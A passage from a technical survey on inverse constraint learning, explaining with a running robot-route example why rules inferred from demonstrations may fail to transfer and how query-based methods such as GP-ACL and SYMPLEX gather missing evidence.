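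Liu and colleagues chose these limits by comparing an agent that was given the planted constraint with one that wasn't, which is effectively the removal test. The agent that wasn't given the constraint tended to break it to get more reward, so the constraint was binding. They rejected speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s because the car starts above those speeds in many scenes. They also rejected gaps of 40 and 60 metres because even an agent that was given the rule often left the road to keep that distance.

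Behavioural scores in the original task can't detect a missing non-binding rule. If a list of rules is consistent with the demonstrations, an agent that plans perfectly under that list does what the demonstrator did, except where several plans tie for best. The demonstrator broke no planted rule, so the agent breaks none either, and it earns the same reward.

The same scores also fail to penalise real mistakes. A robot that has wrongly learned that the archive is forbidden and the kitchen is open still takes the corridor, so it gets full marks. Similarly, most methods matched the demonstrator on the benchmark's grid maps even though the constraints they learned were inaccurate.

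### What happens when the corridor closes

Robots that behaved identically can behave differently after the building changes. For example, three robots could learn different rules from the same trips through the corridor. The first learns the two identifiable bans. The second learns penalties instead, 2.5 for the lawn and 2 for the server room, which are just large enough to make the corridor the best choice. The third treats every unvisited place as forbidden. The table shows which route each would take after various changes.

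| Change | Two bans | Two penalties | Everything unvisited banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Corridor | Corridor | Corridor |
| Lawn route's cost falls from 4 to 3 | Corridor | Lawn (violation) | Corridor |
| Corridor's cost rises from 6 to 9 | Loading dock (violation) | Lawn (violation) | Corridor |
| Corridor closes | Loading dock (violation) | Lawn (violation) | Stays put |

When the corridor closes, the robot with two bans drives through the loading dock and breaks a planted rule, even though it scored perfectly on the identifiable rules. The robot with two penalties drives across the lawn, which is a worse mistake because the demonstrations showed that the lawn is forbidden.

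The robot that treats every unvisited place as forbidden never breaks a rule, but it would stay put even if the designer had left the dock open. A tester therefore also has to report how often the agent reaches goals that can be reached without breaking the rules.

The planted list of four bans and the shorter list of two are no longer equivalent once the corridor may close or carry a high penalty. So a claim that two rule sets are equivalent has to state which rewards and dynamics it covers, as well as which tasks.

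### Temporal rules in new layouts

*ILCL* reports a more systematic test of this kind. Its method, inverse logic-constraint learning, learns rules about the order and timing of events and expresses them in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In one task, an agent must always avoid red regions and must avoid blue ones until it reaches a green one. In another, it must visit red, green and blue regions in that order.

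The method alternates between searching for a formula and training an agent. The search combines and mutates candidate formulas, and favours those that every demonstration satisfies and earlier agents violate. The next agent maximises its reward under the chosen formula.

The evaluation has two stages. In the "seen" environments, the agent acts under conditions like those of the demonstrations. For the "unseen" ones, the experimenters change the environment and train a new agent there under the same learned formula.

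| Task | Demonstrations | Unseen environments |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation (two versions, each with its own rule) | 20 | 10 new layouts in a larger workspace, with twice as many steps |
| Wiping a surface with a roller | 100 | 4 wavy surfaces |
| Inserting a peg into a shallow hole | 100, with the hole tilted by up to 10° | Tilts of 45° and 90° in either direction |

Three numbers summarise each test: the violation rate, the reward relative to the demonstrator's, and the average size of the violations. A "robustness" function gives the size of each violation. For the rule "always stay more than 0.2 from red", robustness is the smallest distance to red during the run minus 0.2, so a run that comes within 0.15 of red has a robustness of −0.05, which is a violation of size 0.05.

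In the unseen environments, the five comparison methods had violation rates above 85.9%, except for one method in the wiping task. Its rate there was modest, but its agent often got stuck at the starting point. The logic-based method had the lowest violation rates and high rewards, but it still broke the planted rule in 63.3% of runs in the peg task. Most of these violations must have been small, because their average size was low.

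A high violation rate can mean that the learned formula is wrong or that the agent doesn't obey it. *ILCL* attributes the violations partly to its training procedure, which allows some violations in exchange for reward. To judge the formulas separately, it also evaluates 1,000 runs that fully obeyed a learned formula. For one formula from the peg task, only 11.2% of such runs broke the planted rule, which suggests that most of the 63.3% violation rate came from the agent disobeying the formula. The corresponding figures were 0% for wiping, and 1.3% and 18.5% for the two navigation rules.

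The 18.5% violation rate may come from tiny errors in the learned formula's thresholds. The planted rule requires the agent to come within 0.06 of the red region, but the learned formula accepts 0.061. An agent that stops at 0.0605 obeys the learned rule and breaks the planted one. A yes-or-no violation rate counts this the same as skipping the region altogether.

The learned formula for the other navigation rule does not forbid entering red if the agent starts inside the green region. It puts the requirement to avoid red inside the part that applies "until" the agent reaches green, and an agent that starts in green has already met that condition. An agent that starts elsewhere has to avoid red for the whole run, as the designer intended, so demonstrations that all started outside green could not distinguish the learned formula from the intended one.

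Two features of the design made transfer easier. First, all the methods received measurements related to the planted rules, such as the distance to the nearest red region. A rule stated in terms of these measurements still applies in a larger workspace, unlike a list of forbidden coordinates. Second, the rules appear to have been relevant in both the demonstrations and the tests. The experiments therefore show how well a demonstrated rule carries over to a new layout, but they don't test what happens when closing the corridor makes a previously irrelevant rule matter.

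### Why learned penalties fail to transfer

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse of the robot's problem, in which the observer knows the constraints and has to infer the reward. Their results explain why behaviour that fits well under one set of constraints may poorly predict behaviour under another.

The simplest example has two actions with true rewards of 0 and 2. The agent gets a bonus for randomness, so without any constraint it would choose the better action 88% of the time. A constraint limits this to 75%, so the agent chooses the better action exactly 75% of the time. An observer who knows about the limit can conclude only that the better action's advantage is at least $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, because an agent with exactly that advantage would choose it 75% of the time even without the limit. Advantages of 2 and 200 also fit the behaviour. The observer can therefore predict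 only that, without the limit, the agent would choose the better action between 75% and almost 100% of the time.

An observer who ignores the limit infers from the behaviour that the advantage is exactly 1.10, when its true value is 2, and so makes a confident but wrong prediction of 75%.

Their general theorem describes every reward $r$ that fits an observed occupancy measure $\mu$:

$$r \in \partial f(\mu) + \mathcal{U} + \mathcal{C}(\mu) + \mathcal{E}(\mu) .$$

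Here $f$ represents the agent's preference for randomness, and $\partial f(\mu)$ is its gradient (or set of gradients) at the observed behaviour. The set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the potential-shaping changes, which never affect behaviour. The set $\mathcal{C}(\mu)$ contains the costs of the active constraints, multiplied by any non-negative numbers, so the observer can raise the reward of whatever an active constraint limits. With the set $\mathcal{E}(\mu)$, the observer can lower the reward of any action the demonstrator never takes.

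In the robot example, this mirrors the difficulty with rules. An observer who knows the lawn is forbidden can't tell how strongly the robot would otherwise favour crossing it, just as one who knows the roof route carries a large penalty can't tell whether the roof is forbidden.

Under Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's strict definition of generalisation, all the rewards that fit the demonstrations must lead to the same behaviour under the new conditions. They prove, under technical assumptions, that this holds for all small changes in the dynamics and all constraint limits only if the observer has recovered the true reward up to a constant. If any reward function is possible and there is more than one state, demonstrations from a single environment can't identify the reward this precisely. The observer has to restrict the possible rewards in advance, so that no difference between two of them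 could be mistaken for potential shaping or for the cost of a constraint.

The experiment used a grid of 36 cells, two of them rewarding, and limited how often the agent could enter two rectangular areas. Some observers knew the limits and inferred the reward separately. Others ignored the limits and inferred a single reward to explain all of the demonstrator's behaviour, so that reward also included the effects of the limits. The table shows how much worse an agent using the inferred reward did than the demonstrator, first under the original limits and then with the limits removed.

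| Treatment of constraints | Cells that may have a reward | Loss, original limits | Loss, limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 20 on the edge | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |
| Separate | All 36 | Nearly 0 | 0.002 |
| Folded into the reward | 20 on the edge | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Folded into the reward | All 36 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The last row is the most relevant to testing. With all 36 cells available, the observer could closely imitate the effect of the limits, so the loss in the original setting was only 0.01. But the same reward did worst when the limits changed. A tester who looked only at the original task would have preferred it to the reward in the third row, which transferred better.

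This agrees with the theorems of Yue and colleagues, which support using a separate cost function because a change in rewards or dynamics can cancel a correction to the reward. The robot with two penalties crosses the lawn because of such a cancellation. But a separate cost function protects only the bans that the demonstrations revealed. It doesn't help with the loading dock, because the demonstrator had no reason to use the dock while the corridor was open.

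### Constraints that depend on the demonstrator's dynamics

A learned constraint can also depend on what the demonstrator was physically able to do. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* describes one such constraint, the backward reachable tube. This tube includes the failure set, such as the space a tree occupies, and the states from which a crash is inevitable.

The paper first proves that avoiding the tree and avoiding the tube lead to the same best behaviour. An agent that enters the tube must eventually hit the tree, so an agent that avoids the tree also stays out of the tube. The tube contains the tree, so avoiding the tube also avoids the tree. The two constraints are therefore in the same equivalence class as long as the dynamics stay the same.

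The paper then proves that an idealised learner recovers the tube. The learner first trains an agent with no constraint, and compares how often that agent and the demonstrator visit each state $s$. If $\rho_{\text{learner}}$ and $\rho_{\text{expert}}$ are these frequencies, the best classifier gives each state the cost

$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)} .$$

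The cost is infinite in states that the unconstrained agent sometimes visits and the demonstrator never does. The proof assumes that the demonstrator behaves randomly enough to visit every state outside the tube occasionally, so only states inside the tube have infinite cost.

That assumption removes the problem of non-binding rules, since a demonstrator who occasionally visits every permitted area would sometimes use the loading dock if it were open. The assumption fails for a robot that always takes the corridor, and the same formula would give the lawn, the server room, the dock and the roof an infinite cost, whatever the rules were. The paper acknowledges that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice and suggests combining demonstrations of many tasks.

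Its experiment used about 200 tasks in which a simulated car drove around a circular obstacle. One version of the car could change its speed and turn more than twice as sharply as the other. The experimenters calculated the true tube for each car with a standard solver. The less agile car had the larger tube, and the constraint learned from each car's demonstrations resembled that car's own tube. The paper attributes the remaining errors to places that the demonstrations covered poorly. It adds that earlier research often used agile systems, whose tubes are hardly larger than the failure set, so the methods appeared to recover the failure set itself.

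The effect of transferring a learned constraint depends on the direction of the transfer. Suppose the demonstrator's car needs 5 metres to stop at a certain speed. A car with better brakes that needs only 2 metres will start braking 3 metres too early if it follows the learned constraint. It breaks no rule, so the problem won't show up in its violation rate, but it may reach its goal late or be unable to use a narrow passage.

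A car with worse brakes, which needs 8 metres to stop, stays safe if it plans its own braking so that it never enters the learned region. If it starts braking only when it reaches the edge of that region, it brakes 3 metres too late. How an agent uses a learned constraint can therefore matter as much as the constraint itself. The paper suggests learning constraints from demonstrators with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all of those constraints forbid, which would bring the result closer to the failure set.

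### Methods that learn to be careful

Some methods aim for safe behaviour in unfamiliar situations without trying to recover the rules. *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents one called SafeQIL, which is meant to make the agent act safely even in states that no demonstration covers. Because SafeQIL returns no list of rules, a tester can evaluate it only by how the agent behaves.

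They argue that earlier methods judge whole trajectories too strictly. These methods multiply the probabilities that each step is safe, so a run of 100 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe scores only 37%. The agent may then avoid anything it hasn't seen, but a large enough reward can still lead it through states that may be unsafe.

SafeQIL evaluates each step instead. A classifier estimates how likely a state is to come from the demonstrations. The higher the estimate, the more of the task's reward the agent gets in that state and the smaller the penalty. The penalty is the logarithm of the estimate, about −0.7 for an estimate of 50% and −4.6 for 1%. Training also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the closest demonstrated alternative. An agent that strays therefore has an incentive to return to familiar states.

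This is useful if the robot can return to familiar ground, but when the corridor closes, every remaining route is unfamiliar. If the classifier gave all four forbidden places the same low estimate, the robot's best remaining route would be across the lawn, even though the demonstrator's detour proved that the lawn is forbidden. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't distinguish a place the demonstrator had a reason to avoid from one it never needed.

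VICRL, the method in the benchmark that learns a distribution over constraints, draws several constraints from that distribution and requires the agent to satisfy them all. Liu and colleagues attribute VICRL's generally lower violation rates and higher rewards in the simulated robot tasks to this caution. Sampling can keep the agent from breaking a rule that the demonstrations leave undetermined only if some of the sampled constraints include that rule.

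### Is it fair to test rules that nobody demonstrated?

Transfer tests seem to be unfair in the same way as recovery scores. No method could have learned from the robot's trips that the loading dock is forbidden, yet closing the corridor leads the robot to break that rule. The result also depends on which changes the tester chooses. Closing the corridor tests the ban on the dock, and closing the dock as well tests the ban on the roof. With enough changes, a tester could make almost any unlearned rule affect the result.

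The objection holds for comparing methods, because ranking them by violations of rules that the demonstrations left undetermined rewards lucky guesses and built-in caution. But a transfer test can also measure whether an agent is ready for a particular use, regardless of why it failed to learn a rule.

Which changes to test depends on how the agent will be used. If the corridor closes on one trip in 100, the robot with two bans breaks a rule on 1% of its trips. If the corridor never closes, the missing ban causes no violations. A tester should therefore weight each changed environment by how often the agent is likely to meet it, perhaps with extra weight for rare but dangerous cases.

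The tester can also sort violations by cause. Crossing the lawn breaks a rule that could be learned from the demonstrations, so it counts against the method. Driving through the dock breaks a rule that the demonstrations left undetermined, so the fault lies in insufficient evidence. If the agent breaks a rule it had learned correctly, the fault lies in its planning or training, as often seems to have been the case in the peg task. Running a second agent with the planted rules helps identify this last kind of violation, because that agent's violations can't come from poor inference.

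The fairness objection also assumes that an agent that doesn't know a rule has to risk breaking it. The robot could stop or ask the owner whether the dock is open. Neither the benchmark's two scores nor the three in *ILCL* give credit for asking for help, so the tester needs to add a penalty for each possible outcome.

Suppose the penalty is 10 points for breaking a rule, 2 for refusing a task the robot could have done legally, and 1 for asking. These numbers are illustrative, since the right ones depend on the owner. The demonstrations are consistent with four combinations of rules for the dock and the roof. Assume a robot that asks gets a correct answer and acts on it.

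| Response to the closed corridor | Both forbidden | Only dock forbidden | Only roof forbidden | Neither forbidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the dock | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay put | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Asking is best on average if the four combinations are equally likely. The robot only needs to recognise that the demonstrations don't determine the rule, which every method could in principle have inferred from them.

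With these penalties, the robot should ask before using the dock only if the probability of a ban is above 10%. If it has good reason to put that probability at 5%, using the dock has an expected penalty of 0.5, which is less than the penalty of 1 for asking.

The tester also has to include ordinary tasks, or a robot could do well by asking every time. Suppose again that the corridor closes on one trip in 100. A robot that always asks gets a total penalty of 100 over those 100 trips. One that never asks and uses the dock when the corridor closes gets an average total of 5, and one that asks only when the corridor closes gets 1. With these penalties, asking on every trip would be worse than occasionally breaking the rule.

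## Obtaining the missing evidence through queries and new tasks

A learner that knows which rules its demonstrations left undetermined can try to get the missing evidence before it has to act. A query is a request for evidence that the learner chooses to make, such as a question to the building's owner or a new task for the demonstrator. Choosing queries well matters because people have little time to give demonstrations and, according to *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ordinary demonstrations may rarely include the risky situations where an AI system most needs to behave reliably. Much of the research on queries concerns rewards, but much of the reasoning also applies to rules.

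### What each kind of evidence can settle

The table compares five sources of evidence about rules that the original demonstrations left open.

| Evidence | Rules it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations of the same task | None, if the demonstrator is optimal | They repeat what the learner already knows |
| Demonstrations of new tasks | Rules that change behaviour in the new task | Someone has to set up and perform the task |
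| Yes-or-no questions | The rule named in the question | The learner has to think of the rule, and the person has to know the answer |
| Observed violations and sanctions | Rules that someone breaks in view of the learner | Many violations go unpunished, and some punishments have other causes |
| Stated rules | Every rule on the list | The list may be incomplete or out of date |

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) argue in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* that a newcomer may not be able to rely on a written list of norms, because some norms are implicit, norms change, and a malicious agent may describe them falsely.

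Demonstrations and questions suit different rules. Suppose a speed limit is equally likely to be any of 64 values. Each yes-or-no question can halve the possibilities, so the learner needs six questions. A driver in a hurry on an empty road reveals the limit in one trip, even if the driver couldn't have stated it. A question is better for learning about a ban on going onto the roof, because the owner can answer in a second, while a demonstration would reveal the ban only if the demonstrator had a reason to go there.

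A new task can also distinguish between two explanations of the same detour. If the robot avoids a route through the kitchen and the archive, this shows only that at least one of the two rooms is forbidden. If the archive has its own entrance, the learner can ask the robot to deliver a file there. If the robot goes in, the archive is permitted, so the kitchen must be forbidden. If it refuses, the archive is forbidden, and the learner still doesn't know whether the kitchen is.

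### How much a query tells the learner

Information theory gives a way to compare queries. If the possible rule sets have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the learner's uncertainty is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

measured in bits. The information gain of a query is the amount by which it reduces this entropy on average. If the rules fully determine the answer, the gain is simply the entropy of the answer.

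If the loading dock and the roof in the five-route example each have an even chance of being forbidden, independently of each other, the four combinations are equally likely. The learner therefore starts with 2 bits of uncertainty.

| Request | Possible results | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original task | Corridor (certain) | 0 bits |
| Ask whether the dock is forbidden | Yes (1/2), no (1/2) | 1 bit |
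| Demonstrate the task with the corridor closed | Dock (1/2), roof (1/4), refusal (1/4) | 1.5 bits |

With the corridor closed, an optimal demonstrator takes the dock if it can, takes the roof if only the dock is forbidden, and refuses if both are forbidden. The gain is therefore $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 = 1.5$ bits. Half a bit is missing because a trip to the dock does not show whether the roof is forbidden. After such a trip, the learner could ask about the roof. Settling both places this way takes 1.5 requests on average, compared with two if the learner asks about each place separately.

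The figure of zero bits for repeating the task assumes an optimal demonstrator. If the demonstrator chooses with Boltzmann noise and $\beta = 1$, one more trip yields about 0.06 bits, nearly all of it about the dock.

The information gained from a question also depends on the prior probability of a yes. Asking about a rule that has only a 5% chance of existing yields 0.29 bits on average, because the answer will probably be no. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner gives each of its 68 candidate norms that probability, so it would learn little from each question if it asked about them one at a time. If the norms are independent, asking whether at least one of a group of 14 is in force would yield almost a full bit, because the chance of a yes is 51%.

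But the most informative query isn't always the most useful. If the cost of the corridor rises from 6 to 9, it's worth asking whether the robot may use the dock, which has a cost of 8. Asking about the roof would also yield 1 bit, but the answer wouldn't change the robot's route because the roof has a cost of 12. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) directs queries to the parts of the environment where the learned policy could go badly wrong, and reports better results than standard methods in grid, driving and table-setting tasks. Its method learns rewards rather than rules, but the same principle would favour asking about the dock.

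Research on side effects comes closer to the robot's problem. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) assumes that a safe agent should change only those features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly said it may change. The agent can ask about other features, and it chooses questions to minimise its worst-case regret, which is the most it could lose compared with an agent that knew all the answers. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with an agent that doesn't yet know of any safe plan. The agent tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. With the corridor closed, such a robot would ask about the dock first, and about the roof only if the answer was no.

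### Designing new tasks with GP-ACL

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents GP-ACL, a method that chooses tasks for the demonstrator by setting the start and goal of each new demonstration. The paper describes it as the first framework for active constraint inference in continuous state spaces. The learner is given a model of how the system moves and the demonstrator's preference for short paths, but not the shape of an obstacle.

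The method first looks for time steps when the existing demonstrations touched the obstacle. At each step, it tries to satisfy the stationarity condition with the unknown constraint's multiplier set to zero. If it can't, the constraint must have been active, so the demonstrator was on the obstacle's boundary. The optimality conditions also give an estimate of which way the boundary faces at that point.

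It then fits a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, to these boundary points. Each function gives every position a number, which is positive if the position is unsafe and zero on the boundary. The likely functions nearly agree close to the observed boundary points and differ more farther away. Their variance measures the learner's uncertainty.

The method draws several functions from this distribution, each describing a complete possible obstacle. It then finds the point on each possible obstacle's boundary where the variance of the Gaussian process is greatest. A demonstration that touched the real obstacle near one of these points would be especially informative.

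The method can't order the demonstrator to touch a particular point, so it looks for a start and a goal whose shortest permitted path should touch it. If the obstacle bulges outwards at that point, the method places the start and goal on either side of the bulge. If the boundary curves inwards, it places them along the direction that the boundary faces. Which case applies is unknown, so the method tries both, requesting two demonstrations for each possible obstacle. It then adds the results to its data, refits the Gaussian process and starts again. With the default settings, the published algorithm makes two rounds of requests.

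Qiu and colleagues compare GP-ACL with a baseline that chooses tasks at random. They sample positions throughout the space and count how many each method correctly labels as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated system | GP-ACL | Random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 99.19% | 94.23% |
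| Point mass in three dimensions | 99.14% | 97.24% |
| Point mass in two dimensions, four obstacles | 97.6% to 99.6% | 96.5% to 99.0% |

Both methods label most positions correctly, so the differences between them look small, but for the quadcopter GP-ACL cut the share of wrong labels from 5.8% to 0.8%. In the unicycle tests, the random baseline's extra errors were mostly near the boundaries. Qiu and colleagues also report better results with a seven-jointed robot arm, in simulation and in hardware, but give no accuracy figures because the seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

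GP-ACL shows how a learner can turn a non-binding rule into a binding one. If the demonstrations never went near one side of an obstacle, the method looks for a task whose shortest path would run into that side. These experiments suit the approach because the learner can choose almost any start and goal, so it can make most of the boundary binding. The method still can't observe the inside of an obstacle, so it infers the inside by assuming that the constraint varies smoothly. This works for solid obstacles but would miss a permitted area enclosed by an obstacle.

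GP-ACL also learns only from limits the demonstrator touches. The robot that stayed 20 metres from the grass would give it no boundary point, even though the robot's detour proves the lawn is forbidden. Using that evidence would require combining GP-ACL with a method that considers better trajectories, such as the one by Chou and colleagues.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

A learner can choose useful queries only if it tracks its uncertainty. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) infers a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single best estimate, and lists active learning among the distribution's main uses. The method accepts incomplete trajectories and even unconnected state-action pairs, so a person could help by saying what they would do in one situation, without completing the task.

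People may find it easier to give longer answers, though. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that someone teaching a car would probably rather drive for a while in a simulator than label many unrelated snapshots. It also warns that an earlier rule for choosing which trajectories to request can prevent learning altogether, so using such a rule is not necessarily better than requesting trajectories at random.

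Another option is to ask people to compare trajectories. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) infer constraints from groups of demonstrations ranked by how badly they violate those constraints. This evidence can reveal rules that compliant demonstrators never had a reason to break, but someone has to produce or simulate the violations. Bıyık (2022) notes in the thesis *Learning Preferences* that a single comparison carries much less information than a full demonstration. A comparison with two possible answers yields at most 1 bit.

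A distribution over constraints helps a learner choose questions only if it is uncertain about the right constraints. Suppose the learner's noise model assumes $\beta = 1$, but the robot never takes a worse route. After 24 trips, the learner wrongly raises the probability of the dock ban from 50% to 95%. It then expects a question about the dock to yield only about 0.3 bits of information instead of 1, so it may ask about something else and leave the mistake unchecked.

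*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets a user set a confidence level. The method is designed to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. It also reports whether the demonstrations are sufficient.

They illustrate the method with a car changing lanes. Let $\phi$ be the share of people who would judge a particular manoeuvre to be safe. The learner represents its uncertainty about $\phi$ with a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, and a neural network computes the distribution's two parameters from the demonstrations. Earlier methods used the mean of such a distribution. For a confidence level $\lambda$, Subramanian and colleagues instead use the value $\phi^*$ that satisfies

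$$P(\phi \ge \phi^*) = \lambda .$$

For example, beta distributions with parameters (9, 1) and (90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but the second represents about ten times as much data. At 90% confidence, $\phi^*$ is 0.77 for the first and 0.86 for the second. More demonstrations therefore allow a looser constraint at the same confidence, which a method based on the mean would not show.

The method decides whether the demonstrations are sufficient by training an agent under the cautious constraint and checking whether the agent earns the reward the user wants. If it doesn't, the user collects more demonstrations and repeats the process.

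In the robot example, the result of this check depends on the task. If the dock and the roof each have an even chance of being forbidden, a constraint that meets a 90% confidence level has to forbid both. The robot still earns its full reward while the corridor is open, so the demonstrations count as sufficient for the original task. If the user sets the task with the corridor closed, the robot stays put, and the demonstrations count as insufficient.

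That answer is correct, but the user can't tell from it which demonstrations to collect. If the demonstrator is optimal, the user would learn nothing from another hundred trips through the open corridor. If both places are forbidden, no demonstrations will bring the reward up to the required level, because the task is impossible within the rules. The check would be more useful together with a method that selects tasks.

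### Learning from violations and sanctions

Cranefield and colleagues learn norms from agents who sometimes break them and are sometimes punished for it. The agents move between the nodes of a graph. A norm might require or forbid an agent to pass through a node, sometimes only after it has passed through another. For each possible norm, the method calculates the odds that it exists, compared with there being no norms.

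Two kinds of evidence change these odds, the agent's route and sanctions. The method compares how probable the route would be with and without the norm. A sanction is a signal that someone disapproves of what the agent just did, but the observer can't tell which norm it enforces or whether the person giving it had some private reason.

In the experiments, 99% of violations are noticed, 99% of those lead to a sanction, and every step also has a 1% chance of an unrelated punishment. Suppose another robot drives through the loading dock and someone punishes it. The punishment is then about 98 times as probable if the dock is forbidden as if it isn't.

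The punishment alone would multiply the odds of a ban by 98, but the trip itself counts against the ban. If robots obey the rules on 99% of trips, a trip through the dock is only a hundredth as probable with a ban as without one, so the punished trip multiplies the odds by 0.98 and leaves them almost unchanged. If robots ignore the rules on 30% of trips, the same punished trip multiplies the odds by about 29. Sanctions are therefore most informative where violations are fairly common. When Cranefield and colleagues increased the share of violations, sanctions did have a stronger effect.

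An unpunished trip is informative in these experiments because nearly every violation leads to punishment. If people noticed and punished only a fifth of violations, an unpunished trip would lower the odds that a ban exists by only 20%. An observer who assumed reliable enforcement would wrongly conclude that many rarely enforced rules don't exist.

The experiments also treat all plans as equally attractive. If we apply this assumption to the five routes, each trip through the corridor multiplies the odds of each of the four bans by about 1.25, whether the forbidden route is better or worse than the corridor. Cranefield and colleagues suggest weighting plans by cost in future work and expect this to speed up learning. It would do so for the lawn ban, where Boltzmann weights with $\beta = 1$ raise the factor to 2.9. But for the dock ban the factor falls to 1.01, because cost already explains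 why the robot avoids the dock.

The test uses a random graph with 35 nodes and seven norms. Two different norms can have the same effect. For example, if an agent can get from one node to its goal only through node B or node C, a ban on B is equivalent to a duty to pass through C. The score is therefore based on the plans an agent would follow under the inferred norms, rather than on a comparison of the lists of norms. Precision is the share of this agent's plans that comply with the true norms, and recall is the share of compliant plans that the agent uses.

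After 20 observations with a 1% chance of violation, the Bayesian method had a precision of 65% and a recall of 96%. Oren and Meneguzzi's method scored zero on both because it inferred so many norms that the agent rejected every compliant plan. The Bayesian method usually returned 18 norms, so comparing them directly with the seven planted norms would have capped its precision at 39%.

The published evidence on how sanctions affect recall is inconsistent. According to the results section, sanctions raised precision but lowered recall with 30% violations. According to the conclusion, however, they substantially improve recall.

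### Rules that people can read and correct

The methods so far ask people for behaviour, answers or comparisons. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) presents an interactive system of the same name that proposes rules in a form people can read and revise.

SYMPLEX starts with a policy that maximises the known reward. It looks for an action that this policy prefers but the demonstrations never contain, and treats it as a first example of a forbidden action. An inductive logic program, which searches for logical rules that cover given examples, then turns the example into a general rule. SYMPLEX penalises every action that the rule covers, retrains the policy and repeats. A person can reject a proposed rule, point the program towards a different kind of rule, or supply an informative example.

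Deane and Ray demonstrate the system in a traffic simulator, where it learns to stay on the road and to enter junctions only on a green light. They then use a larger map where a pothole blocks the road. A strict ban on leaving the road would trap the car. SYMPLEX gives newer rules larger penalties, so the car can obey a new rule about the pothole by leaving the road and accepting the smaller penalty. They suggest that a person who saw the first rule could prompt the system to look for this exception straight away. They do not report how much time such help saves.

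For the five-route robot, SYMPLEX would detect the bans on the lawn and the server room, because a robot without rules would prefer those routes to the corridor. Once it had learned those bans, its robot would take the corridor too, so it would have no further example to ask about and would never ask about the dock. But if the system generalised the lawn ban to "no outdoor places", the owner could confirm or reject that rule, and confirming it would show that the roof is banned too. Readable rules can therefore lead to useful questions about places the demonstrator had no reason to visit.

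### Why exploring is not asking

A learner can also gather data by exploring its environment. In work by Yue and colleagues, the learner tries to reduce the error in its estimates of how the environment responds to actions and what the demonstrator would do. This helps it find the feasible cost set with less data.

Even if the learner knew both perfectly, it could not tell whether the dock was forbidden, because the demonstrator would take the corridor either way. The learner would still not know what the demonstrator would do in a different environment, and no amount of data from the present one could show this.

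Driving into the dock wouldn't settle the matter either, unless something happened as a result. A locked door would show that the route is impossible, and an angry guard would be evidence of a rule. If nothing happened, the robot might have broken a rule without anyone noticing. Exploration can reveal a rule only when the environment responds to violations, and even then the learner may have to break the rule to discover it.

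### Scoring methods that ask

A score for an active method must account for the number of requests it makes. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner could identify every norm without watching anyone if it could ask a perfectly informed owner 68 yes-or-no questions. A tester should therefore plot recovery against the number of queries and compare methods that are allowed the same number.

For the dock and the roof, the results with even odds would be as follows.

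| Strategy | Places settled after one request | Places settled after two requests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original task | 0 | 0 |
| Ask about the dock, then the roof | 1 | 2 |
| Close the corridor, then ask about the roof if necessary | 1.5 on average | 2 |

Closing the corridor first looks best if every request counts the same. But if a demonstration takes ten minutes and a question takes one, two questions settle both places before the demonstration ends. Ranking the strategies by how much of people's time they take would give a different order from ranking them by number of requests, and is closer to what matters in practice. Qiu and colleagues plot accuracy against rounds of requests, which shows how fast each method improves per round but not how much work it requires from the demonstrator.

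The tester should also report how well each method does before it makes any queries. An active method may score higher because it chooses better queries or because it draws better conclusions from the same evidence. To distinguish these explanations, the tester can give each method the evidence the other collected. If a passive method does equally well with the active method's evidence, the advantage comes from the queries.

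Before the test, the tester has to check that the allowed queries could determine the planted rules. Suppose the learner may close the corridor but may not ask questions, and the designer has forbidden the lawn, the server room and the roof. With the corridor closed, the demonstrator takes the dock. No allowed query can reveal the roof ban, so the highest recall without guessing is 2/3. If the designer has also forbidden the dock, the demonstrator refuses, which reveals all four bans and raises the highest recall to 1. The tester can find this maximum by making every allowed query and applying the labelling procedure to the combined evidence.

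All methods should then be scored against the same answer key, which covers everything that the allowed queries could settle. Scoring each method only on the rules settled by its own evidence would reward methods that avoid learning anything new. Under that scheme, a robot that used its whole budget repeating the original task would score 2 out of 2, while one that closed the corridor and then misinterpreted a refusal would score 2 out of 4.

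### When answers are wrong, costly or missing

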